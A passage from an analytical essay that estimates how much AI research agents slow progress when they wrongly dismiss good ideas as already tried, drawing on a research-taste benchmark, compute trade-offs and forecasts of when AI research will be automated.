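With Fable 5's accuracy, the random discards reduce the number of successes by about 9%, which for T = 6 is a delay of less than a month. With the experts' accuracy, they reduce it by 19%, a delay of slightly under two months. Even with those discards, an agent with the experts' accuracy finds twice as many working ideas as an agent with Fable 5's accuracy and no discards. A company in this position would gain more by improving how its agents rank ideas than by eliminating random false alarms.

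These percentages are only a proxy, because TASTE measures agreement with researchers' preferences and nobody ran the proposed experiments. The benchmark also leaves out close cases. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time on proposals for the same question. Perhaps nobody can rank typical safety proposals reliably, in which case the first row is the most realistic.

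Models seem to judge research ideas much better when an experiment can quickly check their judgment. AI Futures Project reports early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. The same model did no better than chance on TASTE. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators expects developers to keep building benchmarks for verifiable research and training models to do well on them. Agents may therefore soon choose ideas well in areas like training efficiency but remain poor judges of research whose results are harder to score.

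### When the loss is large

The long queue protects agents only while they have far more ideas than they can test. If they have 60 ideas and compute for 50 tests, discarding half the ideas leaves 30, so they lose 40% of the successes, and the delay is 4.4 months for T = 6. A long queue can also shrink as compute grows. In the example with 1,000 ideas, the team can test all 500 that survive the check once its compute for tests has grown tenfold. It can write more proposals, but Tang and Yang found that agents' ideas tend to resemble one another, so a thousand proposals may contain far fewer distinct ideas.

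A long queue doesn't help if the check rejects the best ideas most often. Suppose that of the 100 working ideas, 95 are worth 1 each and five are worth 50 each. Fifty random tests from the full list are then worth 17.3 on average. This average stays the same if the check discards half of all ideas regardless of value, but falls to 7.3 if it discards 90% of the five best ideas and half of the rest. The team then loses 58% of the value while running as many experiments as before, and for T = 6 the delay is about 7.5 months.

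Prior-art checks could plausibly mistake the best ideas for existing work unusually often, because they often concern well-known problems with many similar papers. However, no audit has compared false alarm rates for ideas of different value.

The history of language models suggests that a few ideas can matter far more than the rest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a huge gain to the Transformer replacing an older network design, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018. It also describes a mistake that the field corrected only in 2022, when developers replaced Kaplan scaling, a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, with a better rule, Chinchilla scaling. Anyone who assumed that others had already settled the question had a false belief about prior art. The mistake may have lasted partly because it made little difference until training runs became very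 large.

Many agents can rescue such an idea only if they don't all make the same error. If each agent independently dismisses half of the good ideas, ten agents miss only about one in 1,000, and the delay for T = 6 is about six hours. If all ten share the same belief, the delay is still six months. In a forecast that assumes hundreds of thousands of automated researchers, their number may therefore do very little to reduce the delay, since most of them would be copies.

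### A sudden gain when the barrier disappears

A company can also remove a shared mistake from every copy at once by changing a prompt, requiring agents to retest old failures, or training a model that no longer gives up early. Three of the agents in OpenFrontiers went from 2 proofs to 13 offline when a program resumed their sessions.

Suppose agents have always lost half of the useful ideas and T is six months. If a new prompt fixes the problem, useful effort doubles immediately. In the next six months, the agents make as much progress as they would have made in 9.5 months without the fix, and the old delay shrinks from 6 months to 2.5. They could move even faster by returning to the dropped ideas, which would include as many useful ones as they had found so far.

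In the AI Futures Model, this would be equivalent to doubling research taste. If the top researcher is worth four median ones, as Lifland estimates, a doubling covers half the distance between them on a logarithmic scale. Taste in the model improves smoothly as effective compute grows, so the model can't represent such a jump. A forecaster who extrapolates from agents that still make the mistake would therefore underestimate progress, even if the trend had fitted well until the jump.

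The jump is large only under the conditions that made the loss large. If agents with Fable 5's judgment have 1,000 ideas and enough compute for 50 tests, ending random discards raises their successes from about eight to about nine.

### The barrier beside compute

The best reason to think the barrier is minor is that compute may limit research more than ideas do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If companies have many more plausible ideas than they can test, they are like the team with 1,000 ideas, and most rejections change little.

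Much of the progress may also come from sources that a novelty check hardly affects. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of yearly model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold. Halving the number of doublings from recipes would still leave about 23-fold. However, some of the better data came from new filtering methods, which researchers also had to think of and test. The small experiments may also understate the gains from recipes, since the Transformer's advantage over older designs, for example, grows with scale.

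*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict a fixed set of text from the company's own code before any further training. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. False beliefs about prior art have therefore not stopped progress, but progress could have been faster if agents had not lost ideas to them.

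Kaplan's article also supports the opposite view. He writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. If better methods produce most of the gains, losing the best methods would greatly reduce progress. Scarce compute also makes the choice of experiments more important. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes taste as a multiplier on compute, because a model that picks the right experiment learns more from the same hardware.

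The AI Futures Model can convert the loss into an equivalent amount of compute. Its default settings raise experiment compute to the power 0.65 before combining it with labor. A company whose agents lost half of their research effort would therefore need 2.9 times as much experiment compute to make up for it even if labor were never a constraint, and more if labor were limited. A prompt that fixed the problem would require almost no additional compute.

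When compute is scarce, rejecting ideas at random does little harm, but rejecting the best ideas is still harmful. A forecaster should therefore worry much more about a check that discards 10% of ideas, including most of the breakthroughs, than about one that discards half of them at random.

The correction shifts forecast dates only slightly compared with the uncertainty that forecasters already accept. Kokotajlo calculates that full automation of coding would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in early 2028 at 60%. The gap between those dates is as large as the delay from losing half of all useful ideas with T = 6. METR's simple model predicts more than 99% automation of AI research in late 2032 without requiring superhuman research taste, so a forecaster can expect extensive automation even if agents remain mediocre at choosing ideas.

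Recent forecasts have also tended to be too low, and this correction would lower them further. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters, the public and most AI experts expected too little. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as difficult as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations.

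Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Agents' false beliefs that ideas have already been tried are another reason to expect such a gap, so Todd's miss is evidence against adding a long delay to forecasts to account for them. The miss is weaker evidence about research that produces no proof to check, where models still do little better than chance at choosing between proposals.
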